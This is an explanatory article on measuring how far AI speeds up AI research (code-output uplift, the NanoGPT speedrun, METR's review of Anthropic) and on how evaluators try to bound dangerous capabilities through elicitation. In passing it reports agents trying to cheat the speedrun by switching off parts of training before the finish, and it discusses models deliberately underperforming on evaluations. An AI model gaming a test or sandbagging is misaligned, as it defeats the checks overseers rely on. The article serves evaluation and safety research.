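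The formula assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of the other. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily they can do so, and is 1 in Cobb-Douglas. Kwa tried values from 0.5 to 2, and the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers gain little from each extra line, so they would have written eight times as much only if coding had become far faster. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would have to produce 23 times as much code per hour as before. That would have freed a lot of time for other work.

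The answer depends much more on the share of time spent coding, which Kwa set at half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. It also depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If the extra lines add nothing, the real rise in Anthropic's code is about 4.4-fold on the central estimate and 3.1-fold on the highest. Kwa's formula then gives these uplifts:

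| Share of time spent coding before AI | All lines count (8-fold rise) | Central correction (4.4-fold) | Largest correction (3.1-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| One half | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Two thirds | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Kwa doubts the largest corrections. Anthropic's code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and he doesn't think later models are much wordier. He also assumed that AI doesn't help with other work. If AI speeds up that work by a factor of 1.3, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

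Cadillac tasks are a more serious objection. Kwa's method treats the amount of code people write as evidence of how much they value it. If Anthropic's researchers write code because it has become fun, or because they overestimate how much it helps, the amount of code will overstate its value, and the formula can't correct for that. Kwa's examples of Cadillac tasks at METR include a web page for watching agents run and a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks. After considering these problems, he estimated the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5, and noted that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

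### What happens after the code is written

Studies of software companies and public projects can test whether extra code leads to extra results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer took ten months to approach twice the old level. They rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. When the researchers adjusted for the calendar month, the increase was to 1.5 times the old level. That adjustment removes changes that affected everyone at once, so it may also remove some of the benefit of better models.

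Each reviewer at the company came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated tools took over much of the checking, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. A count of pull requests reflects the time developers saved writing code, but not any mistakes that get through a lighter review. The same problem could affect Anthropic's count of merged code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared those who began using AI with similar developers. The number of commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The cumulative rise was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

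The effect on finished software was much smaller. Releases rose 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the research. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks later in development, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of only 0.25.

This result counts against Kwa's argument. If half of the time is spent on coding, his formula predicts that a 180% rise in code would raise output by 67%, more than twice the rise in releases. If research at Anthropic responded to extra code as weakly as releases did to extra commits, the eightfold rise in code would imply an uplift of about 1.7 instead of 2.83.

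Using the lower elasticity of 0.25 in Kwa's model doesn't resolve the conflict, because an eightfold rise in code would then require coding to have become about 270 times faster, with researchers spending less than 2% of their time on it. More likely, much of the new code is worth less than the old, or the two elasticities aren't comparable, since Kwa's is between coding and other research work rather than between AI and human effort.

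Releases are an imperfect measure too. A release can contain more improvements than before, and people may take time to adopt new software. AI researchers also write a lot of experimental code they never intend to release, so they may avoid some of the bottlenecks that hold up a commercial app. Anthropic could test this by counting the experiments its researchers complete and act on, alongside the code they merge.

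## Measuring whether AI research as a whole is speeding up

Even a reliable measure of uplift wouldn't show how fast AI is improving, because a company whose researchers all work twice as fast may still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. Some studies therefore measure results: how quickly people break records, how often they make discoveries, or how steeply scores rise from one model to the next. It is fairly easy to find a rise in one of these measures but much harder to work out whether AI caused it.

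### The NanoGPT speedrun

The cheapest of these studies use public records. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is an online contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a machine with eight H100 graphics chips. The clock stops when the model predicts unseen text to a set accuracy. Contestants publish the code behind every record, so one researcher can review the whole history. In April, METR (2026) reviewed it and counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

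The contest is a small-scale version of pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. At least one idea from it has worked at full scale. Muon, a method of adjusting a model during training, began in the speedrun, and the developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted it. But many tricks that save seconds on a tiny model may not help train one a thousand times larger.

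METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of existing work sped it up by another factor of 3, and ideas invented in the speedrun by a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an idea invented in the speedrun, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants were therefore mostly catching up with published research in the early months, so the rapid fall in training times is weak evidence of how fast research was advancing.

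Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, all of them from late 2025 or early 2026. METR judged the ideas behind them fairly shallow, though not clearly shallower than recent human ones. One agent, Station, noticed that the training code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Each of the four records also credits a person, and nobody has disclosed how much that person directed the agent, how many attempts failed or what the computing cost. The public history therefore can't show whether the agents were a good use of money.

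### The expenditure horizon

To answer that, researchers have to run agents themselves and count all the spending. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on the same problem. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. The budget includes wages, the cost of running the model and computing power for experiments.

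To work out the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind recent records. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time, which is very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR started six long agent runs from a record set in March 2026. At that point training took 85.56 seconds, so a 1% gain saved less than a second. Each run cost about $10,000. METR then retested the final code, because training times vary by chance and an agent that keeps its best result will appear to make progress even if it is only lucky.

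Suppose an agent cuts the training time by 1% after spending $1,000, by 1.3% after $3,250 and by 1.5% after $10,000. People spending the same amounts would cut it by 0.4%, 1.3% and 4%. The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,250, the amount at which both achieve the same cut.

The real horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. On retesting, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the best models' changes good enough to use, though he regarded most as minor tuning. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR estimates that the total human effort cost about $250,000, so the best agent could replace only a little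 over 1% of it before people became cheaper.

An agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000 but lose on a budget of $10,000, even though the larger budget would cover ten of the smaller runs. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit it can reach, so further runs find little, while people are slower but can reach higher. If this is right, an agent's results should depend much more on how much work other agents have already done on the problem than on how much people have done.

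METR acknowledges that the human cost is the least certain number in the calculation. If people spend $5,000 on each 1% gain, the horizon of the agent in the example rises from $3,250 to about $7,000. But its gain at the horizon rises only from 1.3% to 1.4%, because by then it is finding few further improvements. The estimate of how much an agent can contribute before people overtake it is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the budget at which they do. METR's setup also wasted money. The agents had constant access to four machines, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that the agents would have made much larger gains with a more economical setup.

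The expenditure horizon may already no longer work as a measure for newer models. *TasteVal*, an October 2026 benchmark of skill at choosing and running experiments, compares models with human experts and prices the experts' time at $119 an hour. On four of the tasks, it found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the experts at a lower cost at every budget tested. The curves don't cross, so Opus 5.5 has no expenditure horizon on those tasks. METR had expected this to happen eventually, and wrote that if it held across all of frontier AI research, that research would be automated by many definitions.

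However, four tasks cover only a small part of AI research, and the human scores varied widely. The comparison was also easier for the model than the speedrun, where agents had to improve on nearly two years of work by dozens of people. In *TasteVal*, they had to beat individual experts' attempts. Running Opus 5.5 on the speedrun, starting from a recent record, would show how much of the change since July is due to the model. That test would still measure only what an agent does alone, and most researchers work with AI rather than hand it the problem.

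### Discoveries and public scores

Another approach is to count discoveries across whole fields. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted all the public data they could find and looked for changes in slope. Discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, although these are harder to count objectively. Optimizations, meaning more efficient ways to compute something, had not accelerated dramatically.

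The last of these is the closest to AI research, because much of the progress in AI comes from more efficient algorithms. Its public data are also the least likely to be complete. Someone who finds a vulnerability usually wants the software's owner to know, while an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. METR considers it quite plausible that AI companies are making discoveries they don't disclose.

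Test scores are harder to hide, at least for models on sale. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether straight lines or accelerating curves better predicted data left out of the fit on four measures of AI ability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Those models came from a change in how people trained and used AI, so scores can accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing the research. Separating the causes requires a company's internal records.

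### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got access to such records from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when its staff examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They published their findings on 5 November. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of what it could see. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) The material included:

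- test scores for unreleased models
- the history of improvements in training methods, and the computing power used for training
- staff numbers, with records of who had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code written and the amount spent on running agents
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also held about 15 interviews, and two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration often met with its team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

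The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on the index before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The analysis depends heavily on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version still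 gave a rate of about double.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts that more data on the same index couldn't remove. For example, the index may not measure the right thing, since it consists of well-specified tasks with checkable answers. METR's team also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

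### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, not 80% of its total progress. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would still be advancing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

To reach such an estimate, METR had to consider what else could have raised the rate. The obvious candidate was computing power, since Anthropic uses more of it every year to train its models. Steady growth in computing power was already part of the old rate of progress, so it can explain a faster rate only if the growth itself sped up. METR is confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not speed up. Computing power for experiments is a separate input, which METR mentions in its summary only as something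 that might slow future progress.

Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could each have started the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, these causes can't explain why the faster rate has lasted. A large new dataset, for instance, should improve the next model or two, after which progress should return to its old rate.

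That argument is reasonable but not conclusive after only a year. Companies can take several generations of models to exploit a breakthrough, as they have with reasoning models. A company that keeps hiring faster than before could also sustain a faster rate for some time. METR had the staff records it needed to investigate hiring, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

The timing supports METR's view. The faster rate began around October 2025, roughly when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their parts of the work. One said they found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked. In informal polls in October, staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.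 METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. If the rate of progress has only doubled, either the twelvefold estimate is greatly exaggerated or most of the gain isn't making the models improve faster.

METR heard that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom makes advances entirely on its own, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change. In an index of research automation published in September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its contributions.

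thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such projections depend heavily on the choice of curve. If February's figure was 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches 92%. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude mostly leads Cadillac tasks, its share could grow a great deal without much effect on the next model.

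### What the redactions prevent readers from checking

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

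Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He added that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions and that he shares many of them.

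His argument is plausible, but the drawback is considerable. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which republished the report's opening in German, METR also wrote that much of the missing evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Another competent team might therefore have reached a different figure from the same documents. A second outside group with the same access could test this without Anthropic publishing anything.

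### Other explanations for the steeper slope

Toby Ord has made what 80,000 Hours considers the strongest objection. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and large runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Over a year, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 is about six months of progress at the old rate, which Ord in effect attributes to the large run.

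This needn't contradict METR's finding about computing power. If a company increases the size of its training runs in a few large steps, average growth can stay the same even if one big step falls in the later period. Progress after Mythos is a better test, because it should have slowed if the large run caused a single jump. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. However, those three models finished training within about four months of one another, which is a short time for measuring a rate of progress.

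Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the evidence it can't show made it take the doubling more seriously, so readers who trust METR have reason to put less weight on Ord's correction. Readers who rely only on the public evidence are left with a speed-up of roughly 1.4 to 1.9. Even the lower figure is above what some well-informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and has since said that he was seriously wrong.

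Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, as the early speedrun contestants caught up with published research. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR accepts catching up as a possible reason but suggests another, that Anthropic's models had been less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

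Catching up could explain the whole effect only if Anthropic had started about 11 months behind the leading companies. This assumes that those companies were advancing at Anthropic's old rate while Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in one year. Judging by METR's time horizons, Anthropic was not nearly that far behind in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer estimated horizon than GPT-5. Anthropic may have been further behind in other fields, so catching up could still explain part of the rise. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result by checking it against public data, but ended up convinced by it.

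A slow earlier period would also inflate the ratio, which METR lists among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. For example, if Anthropic's rate before October 2025 was a quarter below normal, a rate 1.9 times as high would be only about 1.4 times normal. METR's published summary doesn't establish how unusual the earlier period was.

Revenue pays for more staff and computing power whether or not AI helps with the research, but on Todd's figures its growth doesn't obviously explain a change in October 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. The total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about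 tenfold a year throughout, both before and after October 2025, while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold. Revenue is also only a rough guide to spending, because investors pay for much of it.

Finally, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. But an index made up of benchmarks could also miss some advances. METR gives the example of math, where benchmark scores haven't accelerated much, yet models are now helping to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

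### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

To show that it is still below its threshold of doubled progress, Anthropic needs an upper bound on the speedup. It had little evidence for one even before METR's visit.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model was close to saturating all of its tests of AI research. *wunan's shortform* reproduces a comment by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who objected that the company had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration in the near future. The heaviest users estimated their own uplift at a median of twofold, though Wijk suspected they were exaggerating.

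Saturated tests can't support an upper bound on a model's abilities, and for its next assessment Anthropic turned to a survey of its staff. In a February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research.

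METR thought the survey had few respondents, coarse answer options and leading framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for larger surveys and for other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which addressed whether a model could fully automate research but not whether models could speed it up substantially before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so when it appeared it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

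In August, Anthropic still maintained that it had not reached the threshold, reporting that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's wording was consistent with that estimate, but an estimate just below 2 is no evidence that the true rate is below 2, especially when the confidence interval for the published slope extends to 2.8. The acceleration METR found came mainly from people working with AI assistants, the possibility that the February argument had left out.

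METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the November report and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since agreed in a filing for its stock-market listing. 80,000 Hours reports that the company based this on its current rate of progress and what it expects from its next models. Because the policy also covers a doubling that looks set to happen, Anthropic could reach that conclusion without proving that the speedup was already 2x rather than 1.9x.

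## How evaluators try to set an upper limit on what a model can do

It is much harder to show that a model is below a dangerous threshold than above one, because a failed test may only reflect weak elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an old test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw in software. Another project then ran the same model in a better scaffold. It exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several, so treating the original 5% as an upper bound would have understated the model's ability by a factor of 20.

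Newer models may fail a task only because they run out of budget, which evaluators usually set as a cap on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, points out that a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its practice networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that the newest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

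Tests that models almost always pass don't help set an upper limit either. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, and the results put almost no limit on how far beyond that length the models could succeed.

### The four steps of the argument

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the argument for an upper bound into four steps. Evaluators choose a measure of risk, build a proxy task, elicit the best performance they can on it, and extrapolate from the result to the real danger.

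Suppose a company wants to show that its model wouldn't enable a small criminal group to take over a well-defended business network. It defines the risk as the chance that a group with $50,000 and a month would succeed. It builds a practice network and has skilled staff try to break in with the model's help. It then uses the results to estimate the chance of success against a real network, though each of these steps can go wrong.

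The measure of risk may leave out how the harm would actually happen. If the company counts only takeovers that the model completes on its own, it will miss a model that does the one step the criminals couldn't do themselves. Evaluators also can't measure dangers they haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model trained partly on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that people have missed.

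The proxy task should be easier than the real one. If a model can't break into a practice network with weak defences and nobody watching, it probably can't break into a better-defended one. But this reasoning fails if the practice network contains an obstacle that the real one doesn't. METR lists several ways this can happen by accident. For example, an online service may block anything that behaves like a bot, or the people who tried the task may have relied on information that the agent never received.

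Elicitation fails if the company's staff get less out of the model than criminals would, which can happen for mundane reasons. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. The model's host may also be running a degraded version, which is hard to detect from overall scores.

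Extrapolation relies on assumptions that evaluators can't test on the practice network. One common assumption is that a model which fails every stage of an attack separately would also fail the whole attack. Barnett and Thiergart object that models can learn from what they see during a task. A model that narrowly fails each stage might learn enough during the full attack to succeed.

These doubts accumulate. For example, if evaluators are 90% confident in each of the four steps, and errors in the steps are independent, they should be only about 66% confident in the conclusion.

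### What people could draw out, and what nobody thought to ask for

Redwood Research separates two questions that evaluators often answer with the same test. One is how much a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, building scaffolds or training it further. The other is what the model might do in real use under conditions the tests didn't include.

To answer the question about people, evaluators use a "red team", a group that plays the attackers. The argument depends on the red team being at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill, so if they can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

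The comparison becomes harder as methods improve. No red team can anticipate everything AI researchers will invent over the next few years. But if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests whenever better methods appear, and restrict access if the results get worse. The red team can read the same published research as the attackers, so it needn't fall behind them.

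This solution doesn't work if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) or if someone steals them. The developer can then no longer withdraw the model, so its upper bound has to remain valid despite every later improvement in methods.

A skilled red team helps less with the question about untested conditions, because the model may have abilities that nobody would know how to ask for. Evaluators can instead train the model on the dangerous task, or a similar one, and see how good it becomes. If the model has the ability but isn't using it, a little training should usually reveal it.

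Redwood Research describes several reasons why this might not work:

- Training may need more examples than evaluators can afford, since people usually have to write them.
- Examples written by people teach the model human methods, which may not be its best ones. On METR's RE-Bench tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did.
- People may be unable to recognise the model's best work, so they can't reward it.
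- A model might learn over the course of a month-long task in ways that training on shorter tasks never exercises.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which evaluators have to rule out by other means.

For a threshold about helping novices make weapons, evaluators mainly need to know what people could get the model to do. For a threshold about a model pursuing its own aims, they also need to know what it could do without being asked.

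### Elicitation protocols

Because test results depend so much on elicitation, several organisations have written procedures for it. In its 2024 guidelines, METR tells evaluators to start with the best available tools and scaffold, let the model reason in writing, and use whichever version of the model scores highest. Evaluators then improve the setup on practice tasks before the final test, as in METR's time-horizon tests.

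METR's main idea was to sort the remaining failures by how easily somebody could fix them. "Spurious" failures have a simple, general remedy. They include refusals, software bugs, and submitting an answer without checking it when plenty of budget remains. "Real" failures have no obvious remedy, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" are easy to fix on one task, but the fix could cause problems on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

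Evaluators fix all spurious failures, even those that first appear in the final test, or count the affected runs as successes. They try to remove real failures using the practice tasks, but leave any that appear in the final test. They can treat tradeoffs like either spurious or real failures.

The sorting can change a result considerably. Suppose a model succeeds on 10 of 50 final runs, and that of the 40 failures, 8 are spurious (refusals or crashes), 5 are tradeoffs and 27 are real. The raw score of 20% rises to 36% if evaluators count the spurious failures as successes, and to 46% if they also count the tradeoffs. Some of those 13 runs would probably have failed for another reason, so the higher figures may be too high, but overestimating is the safer error in an argument for an upper bound.

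A developer that wants a low score has an incentive to call every failure real. METR therefore suggested that a third party read the records of the failed runs and check how they were classified. It also listed warning signs, such as a model that fails even easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.

Separate practice tasks matter because evaluators who repeatedly adjust a prompt will eventually find wording that happens to suit the particular tasks they are using. The score then overstates how well the model would do on new tasks of the same kind. This can also lead evaluators to underestimate what the model can do, because a setup that fits the practice tasks too closely can do worse on other tasks, and evaluators who see a high practice score may stop looking for better methods too soon.

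NAAIMES calls failing to separate tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Following AISI, it recommends splitting the tasks into three groups that don't overlap. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five tasks, adjust their methods on 70% to 80%, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. NAAIMES treats these percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks in each group matters more than the percentage.

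AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds some standard scientific practices. Researchers establish a baseline, run a small pilot, and report both the methods that worked and those that didn't. The baseline helps in judging an upper bound because it shows how much the elicitation has achieved. If a second week of work raised the score from 10% to 40%, a third week might raise it further. If the second week raised it only from 38% to 40%, it is more believable that little remains to be found.

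AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. An upper bound for a novice with an ordinary subscription may be far too low for a team that can run hundreds of agents.

At the end of METR's procedure, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR didn't ask them to rule out the possibility that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produced a large gain within a week. It suggested testing the declaration by having another team try to beat the score. METR hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation by these guidelines, and described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

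### Adding a margin for later improvements

Even excellent elicitation can use only the methods that exist at the time of the test. METR (2024) therefore proposed a safety margin for later improvements. The developer would make some of these before its next round of testing, and reckless or malicious outsiders would make others, particularly if they stole the model's weights.

To set a margin, evaluators need a common unit for improvements as different as a better prompt and a web browser. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the "compute-equivalent gain". This is how many times more computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. If scores rise by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, then:

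compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points gained from the new method ÷ points gained from tenfold more training compute)

If tenfold more training compute adds 15 points to a score and a new scaffold adds 12, the scaffold's gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(12 ÷ 15), or about 6.3.

The same formula converts a margin back into points. If evaluators expect later methods to be worth a 20-fold increase in training compute, they should add 15 × log₁₀(20), or about 20 points, to a model's score. They should then treat a model that scores 40% today as one that could score 60%. The developer can still claim that this model is below a danger threshold of 70%, but not one of 55%.

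Davidson and colleagues reviewed published methods for improving finished models and found that most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase would. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who couldn't afford to train a frontier model could afford to improve one.

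In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold. At that rate, a 20-fold margin equals about 16 months of progress, so a developer that applied it would have to treat its model as dangerous more than a year before the unadjusted tests indicated that it was.

The margin could still be too small. The figures come from a 2023 survey rather than new experiments, and failed methods are less likely to have been published. An average also hides occasional jumps. If each tenfold increase in training compute had added 15 points to the buffer-overflow test score, GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% would have been equivalent to using 25,000 times as much compute. Smaller improvements can also add up, although their gains may overlap.

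Attempts to measure the right margin made little progress. METR ran preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how much a modest amount of extra elicitation would improve their performance. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict later gains in the same unit, but said their write-up contained a lot of guesswork. Developers can partly check any margin by retesting an old model with the latest methods and seeing how much its score has risen.

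### What a run of failures can prove

Statistics can put a number on one part of the argument, which is how often a model might succeed if evaluators kept repeating the same test. Let p be its chance of success on each independent run. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures, an evaluator can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of p that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is:

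p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a model fails all of 300 runs, its true success rate could still be 1%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would then have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Runs, all failures | Upper limit for one attempt | Upper limit for at least one success in 100 attempts |
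|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

To get the last column below 5%, evaluators would need more than 5,800 failures in a row. At $100 a run, that would cost over half a million dollars for a single task.

The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a related calculation to set an upper limit on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. In one example, they sampled answers at two settings of "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary. They found no harmful answers at the lower temperature and four at the higher one. A limit calculated from the lower-temperature answers would be valid at that temperature but could be badly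 wrong at the higher one.

Evaluators learn little about tasks they didn't try by repeating a few tasks many times. If the 300 runs are 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, the evaluators still have a sample of only ten tasks. The model could do up to 26% of all tasks of that kind. Even this figure assumes that the evaluators chose the ten at random, whereas an attacker will look for the targets on which the model does best.

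Setting tasks aside for elicitation makes the sample smaller still. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and evaluators use 78 to explore and adjust their methods, 22 remain for the final test. A model that fails all 22 could still solve 13% of similar tasks. Evaluators with few tasks have to choose between better elicitation and a tighter statistical limit.

More runs also can't correct for a poor scaffold. Running GPT-4 Turbo thousands more times in its original setup would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't have shown that the model could reach 71% with a better scaffold.

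### Whether upper bounds are possible at all

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations based on a model's behaviour can't establish upper bounds on what it can do, however thorough they are. There is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's full ability, and someone might still find a better method. Developers also replace their models so quickly that researchers rarely spend years exploring one.

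They are equally doubtful about early warnings. A single improvement in training or elicitation could produce a dangerous ability at the same time as the weaker version that many developers hope to see first. That would be a problem for a plan like Google's alert thresholds.

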